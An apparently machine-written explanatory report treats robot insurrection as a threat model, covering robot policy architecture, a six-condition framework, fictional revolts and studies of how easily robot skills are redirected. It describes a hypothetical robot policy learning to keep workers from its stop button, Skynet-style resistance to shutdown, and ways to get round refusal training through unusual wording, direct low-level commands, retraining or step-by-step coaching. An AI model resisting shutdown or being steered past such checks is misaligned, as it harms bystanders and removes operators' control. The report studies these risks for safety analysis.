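# Robot insurrection as a threat model: what would have to be true for robots to turn against their operators

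## What a robot revolt would be, and what it would require

A robot revolt, or robot insurrection, is a hypothetical event in which robots use force against the people entitled to direct them. Most readers know the idea from films and novels. Writers on military technology and AI safety researchers discuss a less dramatic version, in which humans lose control of robots or someone who means harm takes control of them.

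A robot revolt would require machines that can do harm, something that directs them to do it, many machines acting together, and enough force and endurance to prevail over people trying to stop them. Evidence for one of these conditions is not evidence for the others. Knowing how strong a robot arm is, for instance, doesn't help predict whether anything will ever direct a thousand arms at once.

A threat model is a statement of who or what could cause a harm, how it could happen, and what conditions it would require. The term is common in computer security. The entry *threat modeling* in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology defines the practice as a form of risk assessment that models both the attack on a system and its defence. Usage in AI safety is looser. In *Threat Models (AI)*, Dougherty and Pfau call a threat model a story of how a particular risk plays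 out. They cite the researcher Rohin Shah, who asks for an account of both how people come to build artificial general intelligence and how it leads to existential catastrophe. The security sense is more useful for analysing robots because it includes the defenders.

### Robots, operators and populations

The International Organization for Standardization's robotics vocabulary defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that moves about, handles things or positions them (ISO, 2021). Autonomy here means the ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention. An arm that a technician steers by hand from another room is therefore not a robot, and ISO classes it among "robotic devices". A machine with no autonomy cannot turn on anyone, though a person can use it as a weapon, as with a car. A mobile robot can also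 have means of remote control in addition to its autonomous operation, as a draft of the vocabulary's next edition notes (ISO, 2025).

An operator is the person or body entitled to direct and stop a robot. ISO's 2021 definition is narrower, covering only a person designated to start, monitor and stop the robot's intended operation. A draft that ISO has sent to its members for comment adds changing parameters and programs to those tasks.

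A robot's operator is distinct from its maker and from bystanders, who have no control over it. ISO's draft separates a task program, which sets the job, from a control program, which defines the robot's capabilities and responses and can be modified after installation only by the manufacturer. A warehouse firm may therefore be able to choose which shelves its robots empty but unable to change how they respond to a person in the aisle. Trained neural networks don't fit this division well, because a single network can contain the robot's general abilities and also accept the job as an instruction in ordinary language.

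A robot population is many robots in service at once, whether or not they share an owner, a model or a network. Ten thousand robot vacuum cleaners in ten thousand homes are a population, even though they exchange nothing with each other. Robot cooperation, as ISO defines it, also requires several robots to exchange information and actions so that their motions work together.

### How an instruction becomes a movement

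Many industrial arms and similar robots in service lack the autonomy and reasoning of newer AI systems (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, *Embodied AI*, 2025). The robots that make revolt a question today work differently. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a clear example.

A user asks the robot to pack a suitcase for a trip to London. The request goes to a planner, a model that handles both language and images. With the user's permission, the planner looks up the itinerary and the weather forecast and writes out steps such as packing the rain jacket. It passes each step, as ordinary text, to a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. This second model breaks the step into segments of a few seconds each, such as picking the jacket out of the wardrobe, and sometimes into motions as small as closing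 the gripper. Meanwhile, the planner checks whether each step has succeeded and decides when to go on to the next.

The rule that turns what a robot senses and is told into what it does is its policy. For robots with two separate levels, Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, write the policy as a product of two parts. In words, with the bar read as "given":

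π(actions | everything observed) = π_low(actions | current images, body state, *z*) × π_high(*z* | images so far, instruction)

The actions are a short sequence of future movements, and *z* is the upper level's output, which can be a subtask in words, a path drawn across the image, or a picture of the goal. Only the upper level receives the user's instruction. *z* is the lower policy's only information about the purpose of the job, so anyone or anything that can write *z* can control what the robot does. Some models don't have this split and use a single network to map images and the instruction to actions.

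The controllers below the policy have no information about the task. In the humanoid system of *HWAM* (2026), the upper policy generates reference motions, and a whole-body controller adapts them to the robot's actual dynamics and drives the joints. In *Humanoid Whole-Body Manipulation via Active Spatial Brain and Generalizable Action Cerebellum* (2026), the last stage is a set of PD (proportional-derivative) controllers. A PD controller sets a joint's torque according to the gap between its actual and target positions, plus a term that damps the motion, so it will carry out a punch the same way it carries out a handshake.

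Much of this computing happens away from the robot. Kadam and Parsa found that every model for which hardware is reported runs on a desktop or data-centre graphics card or on cloud processors; small computers built into the robot run only the lighter half of a split system. The network adds little delay. One widely used model, π0, needs 73 milliseconds to compute a chunk of actions on board and 86 when a mobile robot reaches it over Wi-Fi. Makers can also send new software over the same kind of link, so a robot's behaviour can change without anybody touching it. An intruder or a fault can therefore enter through the instruction, the plan, the network that carries them, the trained model or the update.

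### Four cases that look alike

Suppose a one-armed, wheeled robot in a warehouse hits a worker in the chest with its arm. Ceiling camera footage of the impact could look the same in four different cases.

A robot may hit a worker by accident. For example, low sun dazzles its camera, its model fails to detect the worker, and its arm hits them while reaching for a shelf. The blow serves no one's goal, and revoking every password in the building would not stop the robot from hitting the next person who stands in that light.

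Or a manager has ordered the robots to clear the aisle and to push anyone who will not move. A robot that pushes someone is then working as directed to achieve the manager's aim. If the firm takes away his authority, the pushing ends.

In a hijack, an outsider uses a stolen login to send the robot the same order the manager sent. Every signal from the planner down to the motors may be the same in both cases, and the only difference is that the outsider had no right to send the order. Both cases are misuse, meaning harm that serves the aim of a person who directs the robot, with or without authority.

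The remaining case is goal divergence, in which the robot's behaviour comes to serve an aim that no person gave it. Suppose the maker trained the policy by rewarding it for crates moved per hour. Workers lower that number when they press the stop button, and the policy learned during training to keep people away from the button. Neither the manager nor the maker asked for this, and changing passwords won't stop it, so someone has to cut the power or retrain the network.

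Two questions distinguish a robot revolt from a hijacking: whose aim does the behaviour serve, and would it stop if that person lost access? Access has to include anything the person left on the robot, because a hidden file can keep it attacking after the hijacker has lost every login. This is still a hijacking, since the attacks serve the hijacker's aim and would stop if the file were removed.

The line between an accident and goal divergence is harder to draw. Perlo and colleagues divide physical harm into purposeful and accidental, and they list misaligned behaviour and misspecified goals as causes of accidents, alongside hardware faults. That is reasonable for a survey of injuries, but it groups the one kind of event that could be called a revolt with broken sensors. An experiment that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests a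 way to tell them apart. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, which showed that it had learned to reach a place rather than to collect the coin. The same kind of test can work in the warehouse. Operators can move the stop button and see whether the robot moves to guard it, which a dazzled camera would not cause it to do.

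None of this turns on whether a robot is conscious. Bengio and colleagues define even deception by a system's observable outputs and their effects.

### What earlier accounts require

Singer (2009), in *Gaming the Robot Revolution*, gave one of the plainer lists of preconditions. Peter W. Singer, a security scholar who had just written a book on military robots, asked what would have to hold before something like Skynet, the rebel defence computer of the *Terminator* films, could take over the world. His four conditions:

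- The machines have a survival instinct or a will to power.
- They are more intelligent than humans and lack human qualities such as empathy or ethics.
- They can fuel, repair and reproduce themselves without human help.
- Humans have no useful fail-safes or other ways to control the machines' decisions.

Singer thought none of these conditions had been met. He argued that armies buy robots so that soldiers don't have to die, and that a survival instinct would defeat that purpose. The Global Hawk, a surveillance drone, could fly 3,000 miles and stay up for 24 hours, but people still had to fuel and repair it. His example of robots' limited intelligence was his robot vacuum cleaner, which could not get out from under the sofa. That example was fair in 2009 but is weaker now that planning software can break household requests into steps. Singer also raised the objection that a superintelligent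 machine would find a way around each barrier.

A second version, from an interview in Gizmodo's *Why the Terminator Uprising (Probably) Won’t Ever Happen*, replaces superior intelligence with surprise. Singer expected people to push back at each stage of machine progress, but he allowed that the last stages might come too fast for anyone to see. He also said that if an armed robot has an easy off switch, the enemy can use it too, a problem with fail-safes that his own article doesn't mention.

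Both lists are incomplete for this report. Skynet is one computer that commands an army, so Singer did not need to ask how a large number of robots would come to act together or whether they would have enough force. He also considered only a revolt caused by a machine with its own ambitions.

Bengio and colleagues, who write about software, define loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain. Three factors would allow it. The systems need sufficient capabilities, including planning, deception, evading oversight and copying themselves to new hardware. They need a propensity to use these capabilities harmfully, which could arise because someone designs or instructs them to undermine control or, the more common worry, because training has left them misaligned. And people must deploy them in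 a setting that gives them the opportunity, which depends on the importance of the processes a system touches, the channels through which it can act, and the actions it has permission to take.

In February 2026 the authors judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but at levels too low for loss of control. They based this judgement partly on tests of models that were already old by then, such as GPT-4o. They also listed the lack of detailed threat modelling as a gap in the evidence.

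The definition fits robots only in part. Software could escape control without any robot moving. A hijacked fleet falls outside the definition, however many people it hurts, because the hijacker controls it.

### Six conditions and three outcomes

Put together, and widened to admit human culprits and large numbers, these accounts yield six conditions.

1. **Redirectable ability.** The robots can do something harmful, and little has to change before they do it. This is the capability factor of Bengio and colleagues, applied to bodies.
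2. **A hostile direction.** A person's order, an intruder's command or a diverged goal points the ability at people. Singer's will to power is one special case.
3. **Joint action.** Many robots act in the same period to the same effect. Neither source lists this, and Singer's Skynet takes it for granted.
4. **Enough force.** The robots can overcome the people and defences in their way. The deployment setting largely decides it, since a robot can use only the tools and places within its reach.
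5. **Endurance without people.** The machines keep themselves powered and repaired, and in the end replace themselves, without human labour. This is Singer's third condition.
6. **Failure of warning and stopping.** Nobody sees the attack coming in time, or nobody can halt it. Singer's fail-safes and his element of surprise both belong here, as does the evasion of oversight in the 2026 report.

The list omits superior intelligence because an intruder with a stolen login could use robots that are no smarter than their victims. Superior intelligence would still help with nearly every item, especially the last.

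How many of the listed conditions must hold depends on what counts as a revolt. In a local incident, one or a few robots harm people in one place. In a mass attack, a large share of a robot population harms people in many places during the same period. In a lasting takeover, the robots, or whoever directs them, hold power over people who can no longer take it back.

| Condition | Local incident | Mass attack | Lasting takeover |
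|---|---|---|---|
| Redirectable ability | In one robot | In many robots | In many robots, across many kinds of work |
| Hostile direction | For a moment | For the length of the attack | Indefinitely |
| Joint action | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| Enough force | To injure one person | To overcome people on the spot | To defeat an organised armed response |
| Endurance without people | Not needed | Not needed | Needed, unless people can be made to do the work |
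| Failure of warning and stopping | For seconds | For minutes or hours | For good |

The last column of the table differs from the others in requiring endurance. A robot that runs down in two hours can take part in a massacre, but it cannot hold a city through the winter unless somebody charges it. Singer's point about the Global Hawk's fuel is therefore a good argument against a takeover, but not against an attack. The table makes an exception for coercion. Singer notes that Skynet manipulates and blackmails people into doing what it needs, and a human dictator with a robot army could employ people to do the same work.

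The table has no column for accidents because they involve no hostile direction, but they can be large. Perlo and colleagues mention a swarm of robots that gets stuck in a physical logjam and runs people over while trying to free itself. A faulty update could injure people in many cities in one afternoon. In the first hour, this would be hard to tell from a mass attack, and the people in charge would have to stop the robots before they knew which it was.

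## What stories of robot revolt assume

Stories of robot revolt differ most on the second of the six conditions, the hostile direction. Each author has to explain why machines built to serve people would attack or replace them. In *Sci-Fi AI*, the philosopher Michael LaBossiere finds that fiction tends to use one of two motives. Either people mistreat the robots, and the robots rebel for the same reasons people do, or a military system decides that its makers are the enemy and strikes first. In texts by Norbert Wiener, Isaac Asimov and Samuel Butler, machines slip out of control without either motive.

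A story of robot revolt is useful because its author has to supply premises that make the plot work, and a reader can remove them one at a time to see whether the plot still works. The story is not evidence that real machines will behave as its plot requires.

### Grievance in *R.U.R.*

The worldwide success of Karel Capek's 1920 play about artificial workers popularized the word "robot", according to Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*. In the English stage version, *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* by Capek (1923), an island factory mixes the workers from a synthetic living paste. Each costs $150 and replaces two and a half workmen. They have excellent memories and no wants. When Harry Domin, the general manager, orders his robot typist to the dissecting room to prove that she is a machine, she does not object. Ten years later the robots kill every human except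 one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands.

The change begins when Helena Glory, a campaigner for robots' rights who has married Domin, asks Dr Gall, the factory's physiologist, to give the robots souls. She hopes that robots will not hate people if they are more like them. Gall can alter only their bodies, chiefly what he calls their irritability, and he secretly does this to a few hundred. One of them is Radius, whom Helena puts in the library so that he can read everything. He complains to her that people do nothing but talk and give orders, not that they are cruel, and says that he wants no master and wants to be master over people.

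By then, people had already given robots firearms to use against workers in America who smashed up robots, and governments had then bought robots as soldiers. Before the revolt reaches the island, newspapers report that robot soldiers have killed more than 700,000 citizens in an occupied territory and that robot infantry have fired on a crowd in Madrid. Helena assumes that the soldiers in the first massacre were following their commander's order. If she is right, the massacre is misuse, and the same soldiers would need only different targets for it to become revolt.

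In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, robots at Le Havre form an organisation and print a manifesto ordering every robot to kill all mankind, save the factories and railways, and return to work. A mail ship brings bales of copies to the island factory where all the robots are made. Because the robots come from one factory and understand one another, the same leaflet persuades all of them.

The besieged managers argue about the cause of the revolt. Gall blames the alterations he made to some of the robots. Busman, who runs the business side, calculates that only about one robot in a million was altered, and blames the number of robots instead. Capek leaves the argument open. Both men could be right if the altered robots supplied the aim and the others obeyed the manifesto as they had obeyed every earlier order. On that reading, most of the robots don't rebel but simply change commanders, much as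 hijacked robots do.

The robots' numbers also give them force. One manager says they outnumber people by at least a thousand to one, and they have seized firearms, telegraphs, railways and ships. The managers hold them off with an electrified fence until the power station falls.

The robots cannot breed, even the best last only about twenty years, and the instructions for making more exist only in an old manuscript. Domin had planned to sail away with it and dictate terms, but Helena burned both copies on the morning of the massacre to close the factory. A year later eight million robots have died, and the survivors expect none to be left within twenty years, although the ending hints that one humanised pair may start afresh. The robots therefore fail Singer's condition that machines must be able to reproduce themselves, but this does not prevent the massacre. They had assumed that they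 could keep manufacturing themselves, and dependence on people deters an attack only if the attacker knows about it.

The managers also misread the warnings. Domin had seen signs of trouble and ordered a gunboat six months earlier, but he went on making robots. When letters and telegrams stop for a week, the managers wait. Then the mail ship docks exactly on time and they drink to the end of the revolt. They take the ship's punctuality as proof that people are still in charge, but robots can keep a timetable too. The factory has a safeguard, a strict order to send any robot that has a fit to the stamping mill. Radius has a fit, and Helena writes a note to save him. When he later leads the siege and an engineer aims a revolver at him, she holds the engineer's arm.

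While Domin still believes the revolt is over, he explains how he will prevent another. Every country will get its own factory, making "National Robots" of a different colour and language, and people will stir up hatred between the makes so that they never unite. The plan would make joint action harder but leave the other conditions for revolt in place. It would help by stopping one leaflet from working everywhere. But governments would still arm their robots, and the managers' secret, which was their main hold over the robots, would be much harder to keep if a hundred factories shared it.

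### The comparison with slaves

Domin wanted people to live as an aristocracy fed by "mechanical slaves", and a slave revolt is the obvious model for what happens to him. LaBossiere sees a paradox in that ambition: people want a servant as able as they are, but such a being would seem to deserve equal moral status and would probably know it. Firms would want it because they could own it. If they had to pay it and give it time off, they might as well employ people. He thinks such beings would be likely to revolt and that their revolt could be justified.

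The comparison with slave revolts relies on three human motives, which are resentment, solidarity and a wish for freedom. Resentment makes people hostile because of how they were treated. Any order or goal that makes people targets or obstacles can have the same effect on a machine. Solidarity gives slaves a reason to take risks for one another, a problem studied at length in theories of human collective action. Robots that accept the same commands can act together without it. A wish for freedom keeps rebels fighting after their masters have met a particular demand. A machine could also keep resisting if its task goes better without interference, which is the idea behind instrumental goals. The common objection that machines have no drive to dominate is a reason to doubt a robot like Radius, but a machine could have such a task without that drive.

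The comparison between robots and slaves is weakest on the source of their wants. Slaves have wants that no owner gave them, whereas a robot's makers have at least some say in what it pursues. LaBossiere suggests that makers could build machines without resentment or any desire to be free, but warns that these safeguards could fail, or could leave the machines more resentful once they overcame them. The machines could become more resentful only if the design had left them able to feel resentment.

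Pain nerves, another of Gall's projects, give a better reason for doubt. He is making them because robots put their hands into machinery and break their fingers without noticing. He wants to protect the robots from damage because they are goods, and nobody at the factory is trying to make them rebel. But a robot that avoids damage for its owner's benefit may also try to avoid being destroyed in the stamping mill.

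Wiener (1960), a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes a different problem with slavery in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He argues that an owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. He imagines a clever Greek slave who ends up directing his duller Roman master. The slave can do this without a grudge or allies, as long as he has better judgement and his master relies on it. This scenario applies to machines more easily than an uprising does. In a later book, *God & Golem, Inc.*, quoted in The Marginalian (2019), Wiener warned readers not to expect a "comfortable hammock" where robot slaves would wait on them.

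### Skynet and self-defence

EBSCO's *The Terminator (film)* describes how Skynet, in James Cameron's 1984 film, becomes self-aware and tries to annihilate humanity by starting a third world war. According to Reason's *The Terminator* (2024), Skynet sees humanity as a threat, so it attacks with the world's nuclear weapons and then with an army.

The Terminator itself is an assassin that Skynet built, and it follows its orders rather than rebelling. In the copy of the script on Movie script stuff, the soldier sent to protect Sarah Connor calls it an infiltration unit, and it pursues its assigned target through gunfire and flames without hesitating.

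Skynet has a motive to attack only if it treats its own shutdown as a loss, predicts that people will try to shut it down, and expects to do better by striking first. In the film, self-awareness explains why shutdown matters to it. A program without self-awareness would behave the same way if it scored shutdown as a failure.

LaBossiere doubts that a system would see its creators as a threat, especially creators who had given it control of much of their military. He thinks it would more likely worry about being destroyed in a war with another country. It might then cooperate with foreign AI systems to end war, perhaps by ending humanity, or it might keep up an endless arms race and count its own people among its forces. Ending humanity would be as bad as the outcome in the Skynet story, so his objection changes the motive more than it reduces the danger.

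The robots in Philip K. Dick's story "Second Variety" need even less of a motive. As LaBossiere describes it, United Nations soldiers have to wear identifying devices to keep their own killer robots from killing them. The robots target everyone without a device, so they never have to conclude that anyone is hostile.

### Too much obedience

Wiener's essay also describes machines that do harm by following instructions. An owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity, and it makes bottles until the unsold stock bankrupts him. Wiener compares these machines to the magic in folk tales, which grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory.

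His more serious example is a learning machine that decides when to push the button in a nuclear war. Nobody could train it on real wars, because fighting enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine could choose a strategy that wins on points but destroys the country.

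Wiener argues that people often wouldn't understand what such machines were doing in time to switch them off. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, the checkers programs of his day could beat the person who had programmed them, using tactics that nobody had foreseen. People may work out why a machine acted as it did, but only long after it has finished. Wiener compares their position with ataxia, a disorder in which a patient may have sound muscles but cannot stand because he can't sense where his limbs are.

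The bottle factory in Wiener's example bankrupts its owner, but this falls far short of an insurrection. The factory attacks nobody, and the owner can shut it down once he sees the accounts. Literal obedience would become revolt only if the machine also treated his interference as an obstacle, which doesn't happen in the example.

Isaac Asimov's robot stories add laws that conflict. His robots may not harm people or let them come to harm. They must obey orders unless that would break the first law, and they must protect themselves unless that would break either of the others. LaBossiere mentions these three laws as an example of a built-in safeguard. In "Runaround" (1942), two men on Mercury send a robot to fetch selenium that they need to survive. They give the order casually, and the makers have strengthened this expensive model's self-protection. The selenium pool is dangerous, and at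 a certain distance from it the laws of obedience and self-protection balance, so the robot runs in circles instead of coming back. One of the men breaks the deadlock by putting himself in danger, which triggers the first law.

In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the machines that manage the world's economy interpret the first law as protecting humanity as a whole, and they quietly arrange for people who oppose them to lose influence. By the end, people have lost control of their economy, although no machine has disobeyed.

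### Succession without malice

Samuel Butler described a takeover without any fighting nearly a century before Wiener's essay. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, he argued that machines evolve much as animals do, with usefulness to people in place of natural selection, and that people are therefore breeding their own successors. Butler's future machines have no jealousy, avarice or ambition. They keep people as people keep horses and dogs, and treat them kindly because they still need people to feed them, repair them and build new machines.

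The machines in Butler's letter rule even though they can't survive without people, the same weakness that dooms Capek's robots. They don't need to coerce anyone, because people look after them as a matter of "business and interest". This would be a lasting takeover, but not a revolt, because it involves no force.

Butler proposes destroying every machine at once, though he can hardly have meant this seriously. If people reply that this is impossible, he says, their servitude has already begun. But a city can't do without its waterworks, and the waterworks don't govern it. Dependence gives machines power over people only if something directs the machines, and on this point Butler offers only a prediction that self-regulating machinery will one day do for machines what intellect has done for people. Wiener granted that the machines of Butler's time involved only power, with no thinking or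 communication, but he thought the machines of 1960 had brought Butler's prediction nearer.

### Freed, hacked, faulty or used

LaBossiere thinks ordinary military competition is much more likely to lead to disaster than a system turning on its makers in self-defence. An aircraft without a cockpit can carry more fuel or weapons, so a country that refuses robotic weapons falls behind one that buys them. Capek's governments also demand more robots to strengthen their armies.

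LaBossiere sees several ways such weapons could cause a catastrophe once countries have them. The machines might free themselves. Somebody might hack them and set them free or, more likely in his view, turn them against their owners. Faulty code alone might cause a catastrophe, which he calls "the bug apocalypse". Or the machines might work perfectly while their owners use them against other people.

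Each case needs a different remedy, as in the warehouse. The division is weak because its "faulty code" category includes both accidents and goal divergence. An engineer can find a broken part, but a war machine that has learned the wrong definition of victory may pass every inspection because it does exactly what its training rewarded.

*R.U.R.* includes most of these cases in one plot. Owners use robots as weapons for years. Gall then tampers with a few hundred of them at Helena's request, which amounts to an insider hack, though neither wants a massacre. The robots later free themselves. To a bystander, it could all look like one long series of robot soldiers shooting civilians.

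LaBossiere considers a robot rebellion far less likely than nuclear war or environmental collapse, and compares worrying about it to worrying about being killed by an alligator in Maine. He gives no figures for these likelihoods.

### Which assumptions can go

| Story | Does it need hatred? | Does it need consciousness? | What people entrust to machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R.U.R.* | Yes, in a few robots | Perhaps, in the same few | Labour, transport and armies |
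| *The Terminator* | No, a perceived threat is enough | In the film, yes | Nuclear weapons |
| "Second Variety" | No | No | The choice of whom to kill |
| Wiener's war machine | No | No | The decision to launch |
| "Runaround" | No | No | Supplies that two men need to live |
| *Darwin Among the Machines* | No | No, though Butler gives the machines minds | A growing share of useful work |

Hatred is the easiest assumption to drop, because only *R.U.R.* among these stories relies on it, and even there nearly all the robot soldiers who kill 700,000 people are incapable of it. Consciousness is also unnecessary, because the plots use it only to explain why a machine has a goal, which an order or a scoring rule can supply instead. Force isn't essential either, since Butler's version does without it. Joint action by many separate robots is central only to Capek's plot, but it could still matter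 for real robot populations, which have no Skynet to command them.

In every version, people entrust something important to machines and then can't take it back in time, or at least not easily. Capek complained that critics paid too much attention to his robots and wrote that he was "much more interested in men" (quoted by Seton Hill University). The managers in his play wrongly take a ship's on-time arrival as a sign that they are safe. Wiener's operators find out what the machine has done only afterward, and Butler's people can't imagine living without their machines. When owners use robots as weapons, somebody can still stop the robots, but the people under attack can't reach the controls.

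## Whether a machine that can do many tasks can be turned to other ends

In *R.U.R.*, a leaflet redirects most of the robots, while Radius redirects himself. The first of the six conditions, redirectable ability, covers both cases. A person can give some modern robots a new goal with a single sentence, but whether a robot could give itself a new goal is still mostly a matter of philosophical argument. The number of tasks a robot can do is weaker evidence on that question than one might expect.

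### From a rebuild to a sentence

Redirectability measures how little has to change before a machine serves a different end. In an old-fashioned welding machine, cams and stops guide the torch along one seam. Somebody who wanted it to burn a colleague would have to cut new cams, move the whole machine, or push the colleague into its path. A programmable arm needs no mechanical work, because anyone with access to its controller can load a new list of positions. But a basic arm can't locate people, so whoever writes the program has to know when and where the victim will be standing.

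An attacker can describe a target in words to a humanoid that runs a vision-language-action model, and the model uses the robot's cameras to find it. This takes less knowledge and labour than programming the robot's movements. The same instruction can work anywhere the robot can move around, whereas a program that hits a person at one workstation is useless at the next.

| Machine | What has to change | What the attacker has to supply |
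|---|---|---|
| Fixed welding machine | The mechanism or its position | Mechanical work, and a victim in the right place |
| Programmable arm | The stored program | Exact positions and times |
| Humanoid that already has the skill | The instruction | A description of the target |
| Humanoid that lacks the skill | The trained network | Demonstrations, computing time and a way to load the new model |

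Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026) reports that teaching a robot a task used to take hours of steering it by remote control, and that engineers had to repeat the work for each type of machine. In tests of GR00T 2, a robot model that the chip maker Nvidia presented in November 2026, five demonstrations per task came to less than three minutes of robot data. Tuning the model on them took about half an hour on one gaming graphics card. Nvidia said it would publish the trained model in December 2026, and a person with a copy doesn't need Nvidia's cooperation to retrain it.

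Being able to redirect a robot easily also helps the rightful operator, who can cancel a bad order as quickly as an intruder gave it. This only works while the robot still accepts the operator's orders, so an attacker would want to lock the operator out first.

### What a skill leaves out

A kitchen robot that can slice a courgette has learned a way of moving a blade. It hasn't learned a list of things it may slice, and the training method of a recent model shows why. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a vision-language-action model with about five billion parameters, which the US start-up Physical Intelligence built to control several kinds of robot. They train it to maximise, on average over a large collection of recordings, the quantity

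log π(actions | recent observations, context)

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded movements as probable as possible, given what the robot sensed and the context attached to each recording. The context can include the task, the current step, a picture of the intended result, the speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and a label for mistakes, but it has no label for whether the action was permitted. The quality score rates how well the robot carried out the task, and the mistake label covers errors such as a failed grasp or the wrong step. A clean cut could therefore score 5 no matter what the robot was cutting, as long as the instruction asked for it.

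The recordings reflect what robots have already cut. Physical Intelligence tested slicing and peeling on courgettes, cucumbers and carrots, and a network trained only on vegetables may well fail with something that moves or resists. But this is a limit on competence, which more data could remove. Any rule about what the robot may cut would have to come from a source other than the recordings.

Ai and colleagues also tested whether an instruction can reverse the purpose of a practised skill. In their recordings of clearing tables, robots put rubbish in a bin and dishes in a tub. The testers then asked the robot to put the dishes in the bin and the rubbish in the tub. The company's earlier models struggled to follow instructions that contradicted the recordings, and π0.7 did much better. In another test, the robot had to move food from the microwave to the fridge, although the recordings only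 showed food being moved the other way. To do this, π0.7 needed an extra model that generated pictures of the intended result.

A robot uses much the same movements to clear a table as to throw the crockery away, so a one-sentence instruction is enough to turn a useful job into a destructive one. The test also shows an improvement in following instructions. Owners want this because a robot that acts out of habit instead is unreliable and sometimes dangerous, but it also makes the robot easier to misuse.

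A maker can train a robot to refuse some requests, for example by adding thousands of training examples in which somebody asks it to cut a person and the correct response is to stay still. But the robot still has to cut food, so the skill stays in the network. Somebody could trigger it by using wording that the examples didn't cover, sending commands directly to the lower policy, or retraining the network. Perlo and colleagues note that robots built on language models inherit weaknesses that let people get around this kind of guardrail.

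Coaching also makes it harder for a robot to refuse harmful tasks. π0.7 fails if somebody just tells it to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, but it can succeed when a person talks it through the steps, such as picking up the potato and opening the fryer. Ai and colleagues then used the instructions from coaching sessions to train an upper policy, which ran the tasks on its own about as well as the human coach had. Each step can be harmless by itself, so if the coach never mentions the purpose, a robot that has to recognise a harmful purpose before refusing has little information to do so.

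Makers can prevent some dangerous uses more reliably by removing the ability than by relying on the robot to refuse. They can leave a dangerous skill out of the training data, which works until somebody supplies demonstrations. They can also fit weaker motors or a gripper that can't hold a knife, so that an attacker has to rebuild the robot, as with an old welding machine built for one task.

### How general robot policies are

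Robots can generalise to new places, new bodies or new tasks, and they are much better at some of these than others.

Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* reports that the company Figure tested a humanoid in 30 homes that its model, Helix 2.5, had not seen in training. The objects were also new, but the robot's three jobs, tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, were not. Figure says that pretraining on recordings of human behaviour raised the share of whole tasks completed from 9% to 56%.

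π0.7 gives the clearest result on new bodies. Physical Intelligence had collected shirt-folding data mostly on small, light arms, and none on a large two-armed industrial system. The model folded shirts on the industrial system anyway, with an 80% success rate. Ten expert human operators who had never folded shirts with that system managed 80.6% by remote control. The model also changed its technique, gripping the cloth from directly above where operators of the small arms often tilted the gripper. For redirectability, this means that people can teach a skill on a cheap, light robot and move it to a heavy one that could do more damage.

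Performance on new tasks is harder to measure, because it is difficult to know what counts as new. Ai and colleagues report success rates often above 90% on tasks in the training data and 60–80% on unseen tasks or unseen pairings of task and robot. They admit that their dataset is too large and varied for anyone to be sure which tasks are missing from it. In the air-fryer example, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the training data included two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer and others in which a robot arm opened an air-fryer drawer and put a bottle inside. Physical Intelligence calls those episodes quite different from its test, but The Decoder considers them very close.

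Nvidia tested GR00T 2 on 50 tasks that its robots had not practised. The average success rate was 40% with no demonstration, 71% with one and 95% with five. Infobae reports that, according to Nvidia's documentation, the company chose these tasks from ones on which the model had already exceeded 80% after five demonstrations. The 95% therefore doesn't indicate how well the model would perform on an arbitrary new task. The rise from 40% is more informative because it shows how much a few minutes of data can improve performance when a task suits the model.

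Another company, Generalist AI, claims that its model can do new tasks without retraining. Assodigitale's *Generalist AI presenta GEN-1.5, il modello robotico che impara da una dimostrazione* (2026) reports that the model averages 59% on ten new tasks after receiving a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds as part of its input. Up to ten steps of ordinary training on one to five minutes of data raise the average to 83%. The tasks are brief gestures such as opening a zip, and these figures also come from the company itself.

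Scores are much lower in simulation. *VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on tasks without first training them on those tasks. The models averaged 32.9% on tasks similar to their training data and 7.2% on tasks outside it. Nine of the 12 scored zero on tasks outside the training data that required them to combine abilities. One model with a reported 99.1% on a familiar benchmark scored 8.0% in *VLA-GAUGE*. In *Embodied Interpretability* (2026), π0.5, a predecessor of π0.7, averaged 24% on unseen simulated tasks. It could be unreliable even on tasks it had trained on. It never placed cups on a holder, for example, though it took meat off a grill every time.

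Newer designs do better in simulation, though not reliably. *Zero-WAM* (2026) describes a model that learns what to do from a video of a person. The model averaged 46.95% on seven unseen tasks, while two other models averaged 17.45% and 10.98%. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review, still lists untrained tasks as a challenge. These tasks are especially hard for two-handed robots, because language alone is little help in specifying how two arms should work together.

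The companies' results and the simulated ones conflict less than they seem to, because the companies tested their newest models on tasks they chose themselves, whereas the simulations included older models and deliberately difficult tasks. In both, a little training helped a great deal. When Xiao and colleagues trained π0.5 on scenes chosen to address its weaknesses, its score on scenes they had held back rose by 72.4 points. At the end of 2026, the best robot policies could often do familiar jobs in unfamiliar places and could learn some short new tasks in minutes, but they could not be relied on to do whatever somebody asked.

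These failures offer less protection than the percentages suggest, because the percentages measure performance on new skills. An attacker can choose a movement the robot already performs well, such as carrying a box to a given spot, and change only the object or the destination. The table-clearing robot, for example, needed no new skill to throw away the dishes.

### Any aim with any level of ability

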